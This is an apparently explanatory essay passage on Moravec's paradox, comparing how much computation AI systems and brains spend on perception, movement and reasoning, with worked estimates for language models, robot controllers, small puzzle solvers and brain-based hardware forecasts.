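The ratings that improved GPT-4o-mini came from people who can smell flowers. Everything else a language model reads also draws, less directly, on human senses, because billions of people have looked at the world, handled it and written down what they found. On this view, a language model that reasons well doesn't show that reasoning can do without perception and movement, because people's brains did the computing for both earlier and the model uses the results without repeating it.

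This is surely right about where the knowledge came from. Mathematics may have started with people counting animals and measuring fields, and Claude's results depend on generations of mathematicians who did those things or learned from others who had. The Riemann proof does not show that a machine in a world without bodies would have discovered arithmetic.

But the argument about computing power is about how much computing a reasoner uses when it runs. A hiker can read a map in a few seconds, even though surveyors spent years walking the land to make it. Similarly, a model can use the fact that glass breaks without simulating a falling glass. Moravec wrote that sensorimotor knowledge supports reasoning, and language models suggest that a machine can get at least some of that support from text. The builders of such a machine can use existing writing, so they don't have to repeat the original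 observations.

The objection has more force if written knowledge is hard to use. A person can picture whether a sofa will fit around a corner, while a machine that has learned only from text might get the answer wrong, or need a long chain of reasoning that takes more computation than good spatial circuits would.

In April 2024, Gurevich and Blass asked Google's Gemini how many animals would be in a closed space after they put in two of one kind and three of another. It answered five, and predicted there would still be five a month later, although some animals eat others. Any model that has read about foxes and hens has the information it needs to identify the problem. Gemini did better on the same question days later, in early May, still without a body, so the failure probably lay in how it used its knowledge.

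Gerrits (2026), in *Playing With AI*, tested the same weakness at greater length with Zork, a text adventure from 1977. The player reads descriptions of rooms, types commands such as "go north", and must keep track of places and objects that are never shown. Over 40 games, models including Claude Opus 4.5, ChatGPT 5.2 and Gemini 3 averaged less than 10% of the 350 points available, and the best model averaged about 75. Neither detailed instructions nor extra thinking time helped.

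Gerrits connects these results with Moravec's paradox because people learn the common sense the game requires by living in the physical world. Some of the mistakes fit that explanation. Claude once dropped a lantern to mark its path through a maze and later walked into a dark area with no light. But Claude's mistake was failing to think ahead about when it would want the lantern, and it didn't need to have stood in the dark to know what a lantern is for. ChatGPT kept going back to open a mailbox it had already emptied, which looks like a failure of memory. Gerrits tested no human players, so it's unclear how badly the models did by comparison, and stronger models have appeared since.

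### A child's eyes and a library

Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for work on neural networks, thinks that text is simply too small a source. In the 2024 interview that Gurevich and Blass quote, he put a language model's training text at about 10^13 tokens, the words and pieces of words that models read. At two bytes each, that is

10^13 tokens × 2 bytes = 2 × 10^13 bytes,

which would take a person 170,000 years to read at eight hours a day. A four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours, and LeCun estimated that 10^15 bytes have reached the child's visual cortex in that time. Dividing the child's total by the text's gives the factor of 50 that Xie and Alanwar cite. He concluded that people learn most of what they know by observing and interacting with the world, and not through language.

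His figure for the child implies a rate of about 17 million bytes, or 140 million bits, a second. That is plausible as an upper limit, since Zheng and Meister put the capacity of one optic nerve at 100 million bits a second or less. But the result depends heavily on which rate one uses:

| Rate | Total by age four | Compared with the text |
|---|---|---|
| LeCun's: 140 million bits a second | 10^15 bytes | 50 times as much |
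| Lower estimate for one optic nerve: 10 million bits a second | 7 × 10^13 bytes | 3.6 times as much |
| What people act on: 10 bits a second | 7 × 10^7 bytes | About 280,000 times less |

The bottom row is too low a measure of what a child learns from, because children probably learn a lot from things they never act on. The top row is too high, because it counts repetitive data in full. At LeCun's rate, a baby who stares at a blank ceiling for an hour takes in about 60 billion bytes, as much as someone could read in 500 years. Some repetition helps, since a child may have to see many objects stay put before expecting them to. But most of a child's visual data is nearly the same from one moment to the next, whereas people usually write things down because they seem worth telling.

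Blind people provide a more direct test. One of the mathematicians in the scanning study was born blind and received none of the 10^15 bytes of visual data, yet he earned a doctorate in mathematical logic. Touch and hearing must have made up for some of the loss, but if reasoning depended on the volume of that data, he should have been at an enormous disadvantage.

LeCun's argument is stronger when it concerns the physical world. A four-year-old can clear a table but can't do algebra, while a model trained on 2 × 10^13 bytes of text may have the opposite abilities. Each is good at what its data covered. In the same interview, LeCun said that language models lacked an understanding of the physical world, persistent memory, reasoning and planning. The mathematical results of 2026 have made his claim about reasoning out of date, at least within mathematics, but robots still struggle to clear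 a table. Even if his figures are right, they concern learning, not the computation needed to run a trained system.

### From proofs to experiments

Mathematics best suits a reasoner without a body because both the whole problem and its answer fit into text. In September, OpenAI solved a famous problem about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe flowing fluids, without anyone measuring a fluid. Testing whether real water follows the equations in extreme conditions would still take laboratory experiments.

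Williams says the intelligence needed to solve the Riemann hypothesis might not extend far beyond abstract fields like mathematics and coding, so AI could solve the hardest problems in mathematics and still struggle to plan a wedding. Yudkowsky expects the methods to carry over to "anything you can definitely test". It is unclear which view fits experimental science, because experiments are tests but are usually slow and ambiguous.

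Ideas can take much longer to test in a laboratory than on a computer. Claude's first 650 ideas about the zeta function all failed, but a computer can try an idea in minutes. If each of 650 ideas in biology needed a week at the bench, one laboratory would take twelve and a half years to rule them out. An experiment may also fail because the idea was wrong, a chemical was old or somebody's hand shook, while a proof checker rejects a bad step for a definite reason. An AI in a laboratory would have to choose its experiments much more carefully than Claude chose its 650 ideas, and success in mathematics is little evidence that it could.

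The physical part of the work is easier to hand over. Human technicians or automated equipment can move liquids and mount samples, and many instruments already report their results as numbers. An AI that designs experiments and interprets those numbers would need no hands and little or no vision. The argument about computing power allows for human help, although the AI would then work only as fast as its helpers.

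Published methods leave out much of what experienced researchers do without thinking, such as how hard to shake a tube or when a culture looks unhealthy. Models can't learn from text what nobody has written down, and Xu and colleagues found that models resembled people least in movement. A model might design an experiment that is correct on paper but doesn't work at the bench, and then misjudge why because it can't see what the technician sees. Asking the technician or having photographs sent would help with some of these problems. But a model needs its own visual processing to judge photographs, and models still make many of their mistakes when they have to look closely at images.

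How much an AI needs a body depends on the science. Theoretical physics, statistics and much of computer science are close to mathematics, since the work happens on paper or inside a computer. Astronomers can't touch the objects they study, and most of their data arrives in digital form. Synthetic chemistry and surgery depend far more on skilled hands and on noticing something unexpected. The mathematical results of 2026 are therefore good evidence that a machine without a body could contribute to the fields closest to mathematics, but much weaker evidence that it could contribute to synthetic chemistry or surgery.

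## How much computing do AI systems spend on seeing, moving and reasoning?

Researchers can count the operations in an artificial neural network if they know its design, but they can't do this for a region of the brain. Machines therefore allow a more direct test of the claim that reasoning takes less computing power than seeing and moving. The networks that handle language and planning are usually many times larger than the ones that process images or move a robot. This seems to contradict Moravec, but size only partly determines how much computing a network needs, and a network that its builders call a planner may use most of its computing to process images.

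### Two operations per parameter

Networks that process pictures use tokens, as language models do, but each token represents a small patch of the image instead of a piece of a word. For every token, the network multiplies numbers by its parameters and adds up the results. A parameter normally takes part in one multiplication and one addition, so the running cost is about

2 × parameters × tokens.

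Running a language model takes about 2 operations per parameter for each token, so a model with 7 billion parameters needs about 14 billion operations per token. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) set out this rule, and researchers still use it. Training takes about 6 operations per parameter for each token, because it also involves working out how to adjust each parameter, which takes roughly twice as much computation as running the network.

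Many of the largest models use only some of their parameters at a time. These "mixture of experts" models contain many smaller networks, called experts, and send each token through just a few of them. The computing needed per token therefore depends only on the active parameters, the ones that token passes through. Kimi K3, one of the leading Chinese models of 2026, has 2.8 trillion parameters but uses only 104 billion of them for any one token, according to Moonshot AI's description of it, *Kimi K3*. It needs about 208 billion operations per token, compared with 5.6 trillion if it used every parameter.

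### Small image encoders and large language models

A model that accepts pictures usually has an image encoder, a separate network that converts a picture into tokens for the language model. NVIDIA (2026) lists the sizes for Kimi K2.5, an earlier Moonshot model. *GroundAnything* (2026) describes a much smaller model that uses the same encoder as Kimi K3.

| | Image encoder | Language model, active parameters | Language model ÷ encoder |
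|---|---|---|---|
| GroundAnything | 401 million | 4.4 billion | 11 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 400 million | 32 billion | 80 |
| Kimi K3 | 401 million | 104 billion | 260 |

Between its two models, Moonshot AI more than tripled the language model's active parameters but kept the vision encoder almost exactly the same size. If parameters were a fair measure of difficulty, seeing would be hundreds of times easier than reasoning.

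They aren't a fair measure, because a picture contains so many patches. GroundAnything divides a large picture into as many as 4,096 patches, and after encoding them it merges them in groups of four, so the language model receives 1,024 tokens. The encoder therefore needs about

2 × 401 million × 4,096 ≈ 3.3 trillion operations

for one picture, or about 6 trillion if it also compares every patch with every other. That is as much as Kimi K3 needs to write 16 to 30 tokens, which is a sentence or so.

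Seeing a moving scene also requires processing a new picture many times a second. At ten pictures a second, the rate Moravec used for the retina, the encoder would need at least 33 trillion operations a second. Kimi K3 needs about 10 trillion operations a second to write 50 tokens a second, which is much faster than people read. So a small encoder processing live video can use more computing power than a large language model writing out its reasoning.

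Dividing a picture into more patches takes more computing, even when the number of parameters stays the same. *Von Mises-Fisher Mixture Model with Dynamic Shrinkage for Realistic Test-Time Transduction* (2026) gives figures for several versions of CLIP, an OpenAI model that matches pictures with captions. Two of them have about 150 million parameters each. The one that uses patches 16 pixels wide needs 41 billion operations, and the one that uses patches 32 pixels wide needs 15 billion. Both figures seem to include the part of CLIP that reads the caption, so the ratio for the image part alone is probably larger.

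The encoder also does only some of the seeing. If Kimi K3 turns a large picture into 1,024 tokens, as GroundAnything does, its language model then needs

2 × 104 billion × 1,024 ≈ 213 trillion operations

to process them, at least 35 times as much as the encoder did. Some of that work is perception by any reasonable definition. *Downscaling Intelligence* (2025) tested this by splitting visual questions into two steps, in which one model extracted the relevant details from a picture and another used them to answer the question. The researchers then replaced the language model in one step or the other with a smaller one. Shrinking it in the perception step often did as much damage as shrinking it in the reasoning step, and sometimes more.

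The table therefore compares two pieces of software, not perception with reasoning. Nobody has worked out how the 213 trillion operations are divided between recognising what is in the picture and reasoning about it.

Encoders of this size don't give a model human-level sight. Moonshot AI reports that Kimi K3 scores 94.3% on MathVision, a set of mathematics problems with diagrams, but only 58.5% on its own test of basic visual perception. Companies may have kept encoders small because customers pay for coding and office work, which need little vision. A model that saw as well as a person might need a much larger encoder, or might need to process the picture several times, which would multiply the computation without adding parameters.

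### A robot with a slow network and a fast one

Robots make it possible to compare thinking with moving as well as with seeing. Many recent robots combine a large network that runs a few times a second with a small one that runs much more often. Figure AI's *Helix* describes one of the few such systems with published sizes and speeds. The system controls a humanoid robot's head, arms, torso and fingers, 35 independent movements in all.

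The slow network has 7 billion parameters and runs seven to nine times a second. It receives camera images, the positions of the robot's wrists and fingers, and an instruction such as "Pick up the ketchup", and condenses everything relevant into one list of numbers. The fast network has 80 million parameters. It receives that list along with the latest images and joint positions, and sends movement commands 200 times a second.

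Figure AI's *Introducing Helix 02* describes a newer version that can also walk. It adds a third network, with 10 million parameters, that runs 1,000 times a second to keep the robot balanced. Figure AI gives no new sizes for the other two networks, so the table below uses their earlier sizes and assumes the slow network runs eight times a second.

| Network | Parameters | Runs per second | Operations per second, if each run handles one token |
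|---|---|---|---|
| Scene and instructions | 7 billion | 8 | 112 billion |
| Whole-body movement | 80 million | 200 | 32 billion |
| Balance | 10 million | 1,000 | 20 billion |

The slow network is 88 times as large as the movement network but does only 3.5 times as many operations, because it runs much less often. The balance network has a seven-hundredth as many parameters as the slow network but does more than a sixth as many operations.

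These figures are minimums because they assume that each network handles one token per run. That is plausible for the balance network, which receives only the positions and movements of the joints. The other two process images, which take many tokens, and Figure AI doesn't say how many. If the slow network handles 500 tokens per run and the movement network handles 100, they need 56 trillion and 3.2 trillion operations a second, and the balance network's share of the total becomes negligible. By this count, the movement network would need more computing than the slow one only if it handled more than 3.5 times as many tokens per run. But counting two operations for each parameter could greatly underestimate the movement network's work, because the part that processes images is a convolutional network, which applies the same parameters at many places in the picture. The movement network may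 therefore need more computing than the slow one after all.

On most assumptions, though, the slow network, which Figure AI says "thinks slow" about goals, uses the most computing power. This looks like the opposite of Moravec's claim that reasoning needs less computing than perception and movement.

But the slow network has to process the scene before it can choose a goal, and most of its input is probably pictures. If each run handles more than about 93 tokens, the network needs more computing power than Kimi K3 writing at 50 tokens a second, and a detailed picture can take several hundred tokens. A robot watching a kitchen counter could therefore use more operations per second than a far larger model writing a mathematical proof. The robot's network uses a lot of computing power because it processes pictures of the kitchen eight times a second, and it does very little planning each time.

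Other robots show more clearly that the slow part isn't always the part that reasons. *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues, 2026) describes a typical drone with four rotors. It detects objects about 30 times a second, plans its path 10 times a second and adjusts its flight 200 times a second. Its three-dimensional map of the surroundings, which is part of perception, updates only about twice a second because mapping takes so much computation. *ZimaBlue* (2026) describes a robot system called AHA-WAM whose slow network plans by predicting video, which is closer to imagining a scene than to abstract reasoning.

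The ratio between the two networks also partly reflects engineering convenience. For years, a robot's need for quick reactions limited the size of its main network. *Decoupled Asynchronous System for Humanoids (DASH)* (2026) removes that limit by letting the controller keep using the large network's most recent output. Engineers can then make the large network as big as the hardware allows without slowing the robot's reactions, so its size reflects the available hardware rather than the amount of computing that planning needs.

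### Cheap movement, but not yet human movement

The small networks for movement are not good evidence against Moravec, because the robots that use them don't move as well as people do. According to Figure AI, Helix 02 can unload and reload a dishwasher in a four-minute sequence of 61 actions and push exactly 5 millilitres from a syringe. But these are the company's own demonstrations, and robots often fail at tasks they have no special training for. An 80-million-parameter network that can do some of what a human hand does gives only a lower limit on the computation needed to do all of it.

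Balance is a better case because the task is narrower and the network does it while the robot walks and carries dishes. Figure AI says this network replaced 109,504 lines of hand-written code. By the rule of two operations per parameter, it needs only about 20 billion operations a second. If both figures are right, walking was hard to program but takes little computation, like the flight of a bee. This supports Moravec's view about programming but counts against his view about computing power.

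Erdil argues that humans have an advantage in perception and movement because of better algorithms rather than more computation. He notes that leading AI systems already use about as much compute as a brain, or more, and learn from far more data. If he is right, robots could become much more skilful without larger controllers once somebody finds comparable algorithms. Until then, engineers might have to compensate with larger controllers, and a robot hand as capable as a person's could need far more computation than the human brain uses for the same job. In either case, the size of today's controllers is a poor guide to how much computation human skill requires.

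The language side of the comparison has the opposite problem, since much of a large network's size has nothing to do with planning. A robot picked up a toy cactus when Figure AI asked it to "Pick up the desert item". To do that, its slow network had to store the fact that cacti grow in deserts. But the network's 7 billion parameters came from a model that others had trained on internet data, and most of what that model learned is irrelevant to moving objects around a kitchen.

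Mixture-of-experts models show that stored knowledge can take a lot of memory without adding much computation. Kimi K3 uses 104 billion parameters, about 4% of its total, to process each token. Even these may contain much more knowledge than a single step of reasoning uses, so the part needed for reasoning might be quite small. Nobody knows how to separate the parameters used for reasoning from those that store knowledge.

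### Does dexterity need a large network?

In *GEN-0 / Embodied Foundation Models That Scale with Physical Interaction*, published in November 2025, the robotics company Generalist reported that a network has to be above a certain size to learn from large amounts of physical experience. This is nearly the opposite of what Helix's small controllers suggest. Generalist trained models of different sizes on 270,000 hours of recordings it had collected of people and machines handling objects in homes, warehouses and workplaces.

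Generalist then measured how well each model predicted the next action in a long task that was not in its training data. The model with 1 billion parameters soon stopped improving, even with more training, while models with 6 and 7 billion kept improving. Generalist calls this loss of the ability to learn "ossification". Researchers had seen it before in language models, but in much smaller ones, with about 10 million parameters. Generalist linked the difference to Moravec's paradox, and wrote that perception and dexterity demand "far more computational complexity than abstract reasoning".

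This evidence comes from Generalist, a company that sells robot models, and it mainly measured prediction error rather than whether robots completed their tasks. Generalist also found that robots succeeded more often after more pretraining, in tests where the judges didn't know which model they were watching, but those tests varied the amount of data rather than the size of the model.

Even if the threshold is real, the comparison with language doesn't show what Generalist says it does. A language model with 10 million parameters that has stopped learning from text can't reason abstractly. The result suggests that a network must be larger to keep learning from recordings of physical activity than from text, which could simply mean that the recordings contain more varied detail. Comparing dexterity with reasoning would require finding the smallest network that reaches a given human standard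 in each. According to public information, the best robot models of known size have several billion parameters, and leading reasoning models such as Kimi K3 have around a hundred billion active parameters, but neither figure is known to be the minimum.

GEN-0 is still useful evidence against treating Helix's 80-million-parameter network as all the computing needed for movement. In Helix, much of the perceptual work happens in the 7-billion-parameter network, which builds on what it learned from the internet. By contrast, Generalist (2026) says that about 99% of the parameters in GEN-1, the successor to GEN-0, were trained from scratch. General knowledge from a language model therefore can't account for most of GEN-1's size, whatever that size is.

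In April 2026, Generalist reported that GEN-1 succeeded 99% of the time on tasks where GEN-0 averaged 64%, after about an hour of robot practice on each task. Models without pretraining averaged 19%. The tasks included folding boxes and servicing robot vacuum cleaners hundreds of times in a row. Generalist acknowledges that GEN-1 doesn't reach 99% on every task it has tried. The results also don't show that dexterity needs a bigger network, because the company didn't publish GEN-1's size, and the model had more data and better algorithms than GEN-0.

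### Very small networks that solve puzzles

If reasoning needs little computation, it should be possible to build a small network that reasons well. Two systems from 2025, neither of them a language model, come closest. The Hierarchical Reasoning Model, from the company Sapient Intelligence, has 27 million parameters, and the Tiny Recursive Model, from a Samsung laboratory in Montreal, has at most 7 million. Each receives a puzzle as a grid and revises its answer by running the same small network over the grid repeatedly.

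Both were tested on hard sudokus, mazes and ARC-AGI puzzles. In an ARC-AGI puzzle, the solver sees a few pairs of coloured grids, works out the rule that turns the first grid in each pair into the second, and applies it to a new grid.

| | Hard sudokus | Mazes | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hierarchical Reasoning Model | 55% | 75% | 40% | 5% |
| Tiny Recursive Model | 87% | 85% | 45% | 8% |

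These scores are higher than those of some language models that are thousands of times larger and were leading products earlier the same year. This shows that a model with very few parameters can do a certain kind of reasoning.

It takes more computation than the parameter count suggests, because the network uses each parameter many times. Suppose that a network with 7 million parameters passes over a grid of 900 squares 300 times. It then needs

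2 × 7 million × 900 × 300 ≈ 3.8 trillion operations,

about what Kimi K3 needs to write 18 tokens. That is still remarkably little for a puzzle that a large model might discuss for thousands of tokens.

But these networks can't do much else. They have to train on each kind of puzzle separately, and one that has learned sudoku can't solve a maze. They can't read a question, look up a fact or explain an answer. For ARC-AGI, they also train on the worked examples that come with the test puzzles, so they have some preparation for each new rule. The organisation that runs ARC-AGI examined the Hierarchical Reasoning Model and found that replacing it with an ordinary network of the same size worked nearly as well. Most of the benefit came from repeatedly revising the answer.

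In that respect they resemble STRIPS, the planning program that ran on the robot Shakey. Both show that reasoning can take very little computing once a person has put the problem into a suitable form. But someone planning an experiment rarely starts with a complete grid and a fixed set of legal moves.

### Language models with a few billion parameters

Small language models are much more flexible. VibeThinker-1.5B, which the Chinese company Weibo released in November 2025, has 1.5 billion parameters. It scored 74% on the 2025 problems from AIME, a difficult American mathematics competition for high-school students. The original DeepSeek R1, which was among the best models in the world at the start of that year, scored 70% with over 400 times as many parameters.

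VibeThinker scored 47% on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, compared with 72% for DeepSeek R1 and 93.5% for Kimi K3. A competition problem contains nearly everything needed to solve it, while a question about organic chemistry assumes years of study. So the small model may lack knowledge rather than the ability to reason, as we would expect if most of a large model's parameters store facts. But its developers also trained it specifically for mathematics and code, which partly explains the gap on science questions.

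Some enthusiasts think looking facts up could solve the problem. In *The UnReasonable Effectiveness of small LLMs*, the blogger dnhkng proposes pairing a reasoning model of about 14 billion parameters with a searchable database of facts. Models of that size can run on a home computer, and the post cites two that did well on older tests. Phi-4 scored 84.8% on MMLU, a 57-subject exam on which human experts score about 90%, and a Qwen3 model scored 92% on school mathematics problems.

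A database helps a model only if the model can produce a useful search query. A chemist recognizes an odd result from what she already knows, before she looks anything up. A model would need enough of that knowledge in its parameters to flag the same result. How much it would need is an open question.

The same post tries to predict the size of a reasoning model from the brain. It divides the parameters of three AI systems, for speech recognition, speech production and vision, by the number of neurons in a brain area that does similar work, and gets ratios from 0.8 to 6. Multiplying these ratios by the 1.3 billion neurons it assigns to the prefrontal cortex gives 1 to 8 billion parameters. The post presents this estimate as speculative, and the estimate depends almost entirely on which brain area one picks. For vision, the post compares a model of 224 million parameters with the 140 million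 neurons of the primary visual cortex. Using the roughly 5 billion neurons in all of the visual cortex instead would lower the ratio to 0.04 and the predicted size of the reasoning model to less than 60 million parameters.

### The cost of long chains of thought

A model's size determines how much computation each token takes, but reasoning models write many tokens before they answer. This chain of thought lets a model try an approach, find a mistake and start again, and its length can affect the total computation more than the size of the network does. VibeThinker needs about 3 billion operations per token. If it writes 40,000 tokens on a competition problem, it uses about 120 trillion operations, as many as Kimi K3 uses to write fewer than 600 tokens.

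Leading models combine large networks with long chains. Kimi K3 always reasons before it answers, and can keep about a million tokens in view. On BrowseComp, which tests whether a model can find obscure facts on the web, Moonshot AI let it accumulate 300,000 tokens before compressing its notes and continuing. Processing that many tokens takes about

2 × 104 billion × 300,000 ≈ 62,000 trillion operations.

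One difficult search can use as much computation as Kimi K3's image encoder needs to process nearly 19,000 large pictures, or about half an hour of video at ten pictures a second. This counts only the encoder's share of the work of processing the pictures.

Long chains also make each token more expensive, because the model compares every new token with the ones before it. Kaplan and colleagues could ignore this cost, since they worked with texts of 1,024 tokens. *LEAP-LLM* (2026) gives the fuller formula, in which each earlier token adds about

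4 × layers × width

operations, where the width is how many numbers the network uses to represent a token. An ordinary network with Kimi K3's 93 layers and width of 7,168 would need about 2.7 million extra operations for each earlier token. After about 78,000 tokens, looking back would take as much computation as everything else the network does. Kimi K3 avoids much of this by using a cheaper method in 69 of its layers.

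All this computation doesn't guarantee a good answer. On CritPt, a set of research-level physics problems, Kimi K3 scored 23.4% at its highest reasoning setting, and the best model Moonshot AI compared it with scored 32.3%. Stronger models have appeared since those July 2026 results, but no small model has come close to doing this kind of research.

The most demanding reasoning uses many copies of a model at once. When Claude improved the bound on the zeros of the zeta function, about 60 copies worked for a day and a half. Anthropic hasn't published Claude's size or speed, but if each copy had as many active parameters as Kimi K3 and wrote 50 tokens a second throughout, they would have written nearly 400 million tokens. Writing them would have taken about 8 × 10^19 operations, over 600,000 times as many as VibeThinker's 40,000-token solution, not counting the operations needed to process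 input.

The search took a very large number of operations, but it had no deadline. Spread over a year, they would average about 2.6 trillion a second, less than a tenth of what Kimi K3's image encoder would need to process live video in real time.

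## How much less than a whole brain could a planning and scientific AI need?

Guesses about the hardware such an AI would need range from a single chip made in 1982 to several thousand modern graphics cards. In the formula *B* × *f* / *e*, the argument from Moravec's paradox is about *f*, the share of a brain's compute that planning and science need. But the people who make the lowest guesses rely mostly on *e*, the efficiency of software. They think the brain did not evolve to do science, so a good program could do the same work with much less computation.

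### A chip from 1982

Yudkowsky made the lowest guess, which Steven Byrnes, who works on the safety of brain-like AI, quotes in *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI* (2023). Yudkowsky said that a superintelligence could probably run a mind equal to a person's, at human speed, on a 286, an Intel chip from 1982, though perhaps with "less fine motor control". He also wouldn't be surprised if people could eventually run artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI with the full range of human mental abilities, on a home computer from 1995. He didn't know whether coming close would take them a hundred years or a thousand, so this is a guess about the limits of programming rather than a forecast.

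Byrnes knew of no written justification for either claim, but he did find an objection to the first one. Someone on an internet forum had worked out how long a 286 would take to find a ball in a small black-and-white picture. The picture has 76,800 pixels. A simple filter does nine multiplications and nine additions for each pixel, which takes the chip about 180 ticks of its clock. A fast 286 ticks 12.5 million times a second, so one picture takes

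76,800 pixels × 180 ticks ÷ 12.5 million ticks a second ≈ 1.1 seconds.

A robot that needs three pictures to predict the ball's path would be far too late to catch it. A programmer with computer vision experience replied that no sensible program would filter the whole picture, since a program could check one pixel in 16 until it found the player, and then look only at the area around the ball.

The dispute about catching a ball doesn't matter for a machine that only does science. Byrnes's own objection, about memory, is more serious because it applies to reasoning too. A 286 can use at most 16 megabytes of memory. Byrnes suspects that a person's knowledge of the world wouldn't fit in that, and that the chip is too slow to keep recomputing what it can't store.

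The chip does roughly a million operations a second, about a billion times fewer than the 10^15 FLOP/s that Carlsmith thinks is probably enough to match a brain. If a reasoner needed only 1.4% of the brain, the lowest estimate from neuron counts, its software would still have to be more than ten million times as efficient as the brain. So leaving out sight and movement explains very little of why Yudkowsky's guess is so low.

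### A crow designed for science

Paul Christiano, then a researcher at OpenAI, made a more moderate suggestion in a 2018 interview. He thought an AI no smarter than a crow could conceivably "outcompete humans pretty badly" at science and engineering if it were designed for them.

His reasoning starts from chess, where a program with a "brain" much smaller than an insect's can beat any human, even though people once thought that chess drew on all of their intelligence. Byrnes checked the size comparison and found it plausible. A network that plays superhuman chess probably has fewer than 50 million parameters, while a honey bee has about a billion synapses. The comparison slightly understates the computing that chess takes, because a chess program runs its network on many positions before each move.

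People play chess with abilities that evolved for other purposes, such as handling objects and dealing with each other. That makes them far better than someone following a simple chess program with pencil and paper, but far worse than a chess program that used as much computation as a brain. Christiano expected science to fall in between. The human brain is better suited to science than to chess, but nobody knows how much better. He thought AI could transform technology with a tenth of a human brain's computation, and that a hundredth or a thousandth was plausible.

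A crow's brain is near the middle of that range. According to *Ravens, New Caledonian crows and jackdaws parallel great apes in motor self-regulation*, a chimpanzee's brain is about 26 times as large as a raven's. A human brain is three to four times as large as a chimpanzee's, or roughly 100 times as large as the raven's. But bird neurons are small and tightly packed. *Bird brains* reports that songbirds, the group that includes crows and ravens, have about twice as many neurons as primates with brains of similar size. If a primate with a raven-sized brain would have a hundredth of the human total, a raven has about

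86 billion ÷ 100 × 2 ≈ 1.7 billion neurons,

or 2% of the human number.

Birds also divide their neurons differently from mammals. *Parrots have evolved a primate-like telencephalic-midbrain-cerebellar circuit* gives songbirds 0.98 neurons in the pallium, the counterpart of the mammalian cortex, for every neuron in the cerebellum, compared with 0.26 in mammals. At the songbird ratio, a raven would have about 0.8 billion neurons in its pallium, or 5% of the number in the human cortex. The true figure is probably higher, because larger-brained birds have a larger share of their neurons in the forebrain.

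Crows can do some planning with these neurons. In *New Caledonian crows plan for specific future tool use*, Boeckle, Schiestl and colleagues (2020) showed crows a device with food inside, offered them a choice of five objects five minutes later, and let them use the device ten minutes after that. The researchers concluded that the crows could plan for a specific future event. In *New Caledonian Crows Use Mental Representations to Solve Metatool Problems*, Gruber, Schiestl and colleagues (2019) gave crows tasks in which they had to use one tool to get another and avoid a device that held a useless tool. The crows could not see one stage from the next. *Macphail's Null Hypothesis of Vertebrate Intelligence* describes this as planning up to three steps ahead.

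Other results are less consistent. Scrub jays store food in places where they expect to get no breakfast, but *Dimensions of corvid consciousness* notes that the finding did not replicate in Canada jays. Ravens matched chimpanzees' perfect score on a test of whether an animal can resist reaching straight for food behind a transparent barrier. The test measures self-control, which is useful for planning, but designing an experiment requires much more. *Endothermy, neuron counts, and other issues* also warns that neuron count is a noisy guide to intelligence, especially in animals as distantly related as birds and mammals.

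The crow experiments show that a brain with about 2% of a human's neurons can plan a few steps ahead while also seeing, flying and controlling a body. They don't show how much more computation science takes. Christiano used the crow as a measure of computing power, not as a model for the machine's design. He was suggesting that engineers could organize that much computation to do science, as they have organized much less to play chess.

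Christiano also expected the brain to be close to maximally efficient at some tasks that use most of its resources, according to a note in Open Philanthropy's *New Report on How Much Computational Power It Takes*. If scientific discovery depends on one of those tasks, the computing power of a crow's brain won't be enough.

### Byrnes's gaming computer

Byrnes tried to work out an upper limit from the brain. The AI he had in mind could do original science as well as the mathematician John von Neumann, and programmers would already have had about three years to make it efficient. He gave a 75% probability that such an AI could run at human speed on one gaming computer with an RTX 4090. This was Nvidia's best gaming graphics card in January 2023, and it can do about 8.3 × 10^13 FLOP/s.

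He started from Carlsmith's main method, which counts the signals that cross synapses. In the summary that Open Philanthropy published, Carlsmith gives the brain 10^14 to 10^15 synapses, each of which passes on between 0.1 and 1 signal a second. He allows 1 to 100 operations to reproduce the effect of each signal. Multiplying the low figures together, and then the high ones, gives

10^14 × 0.1 × 1 = 10^13 FLOP/s, and

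10^15 × 1 × 100 = 10^17 FLOP/s.

Byrnes thinks the low figures are closer to the truth. He traced the estimate of 10^15 synapses to an unexplained number in a talk and some generous rounding. He also thinks one operation per signal is enough, so he estimates 10^13 to 10^14 FLOP/s.

He would then divide by a large factor, perhaps 100, because a programmer who understood how the brain learns would not have to imitate its neurons. A laptop, for example, does far less work multiplying two numbers directly than simulating every transistor in a pocket calculator that is multiplying them. Byrnes's other example is the Super Nintendo, a games console from 1990 that ran at about 3 megahertz. In 2011, a programmer trying to imitate the console perfectly had trouble running its games at full speed on a computer with a clock a thousand times as fast, although less faithful programs had run the same games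 on 25-megahertz computers in the 1990s.

Byrnes admits that he gives no justification for the figure of 100. The examples show that careless imitation wastes a lot of computation. But engineers designed the calculator and the console, and nobody yet knows how to write the equivalent program for a brain.

Byrnes then considers what a machine could leave out. He thinks dropping brain functions that an AGI doesn't need, such as smell, would save "a factor of 2 or something, not orders of magnitude". He expects a larger but uncertain saving because evolution hasn't had time to adapt the brain to doing science. He therefore agrees with believers in Moravec's argument that a scientific AI could run on modest hardware, but he doesn't share their main reason for thinking so.

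Byrnes's factor of 2 may be too small for a machine that only reasons, because he has a general intelligence in mind. In *Foom & Doom 1* (2025), he expects it to learn to control an unfamiliar robot within hours, as a person can. Such a machine needs most of what the brain uses to see and move. He also thinks the cerebellum mostly makes up for slow nerve signals, a problem computer chips don't have. If so, an engineer could leave out the cerebellum, which has four fifths of the brain's neurons but a much smaller share of its synapses.

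Byrnes calls 10^14 FLOP/s, before any of these savings, a very conservative upper limit. The median of 108 forecasts on the prediction site Metaculus was much higher, at 3 × 10^17 FLOP/s, or about 3,600 such cards, even though the AI had to pass an easier test. Byrnes suspects the forecasters were imagining a scaled-up language model instead of a better algorithm.

### Cannell on wiring and memory

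Jacob Cannell, who also writes about the brain as a guide to AI, accepted about 10^14 signals a second as a fair estimate but objected that a graphics card can't process them at its advertised speed.

Graphics cards are fast at multiplying large, full tables of numbers. The brain's wiring is sparse, which means that each neuron connects to only a small fraction of the neurons near it. Written out as a table, the wiring would consist mostly of zeros, and the card would multiply those too. Cannell estimated that the full table would have at least ten times as many entries as there are synapses. The card would also have to go through every entry about 100 times a second, whether or not a signal had arrived. That comes to

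10^15 entries × 100 times a second = 10^17 FLOP/s,

a thousand times Byrnes's limit.

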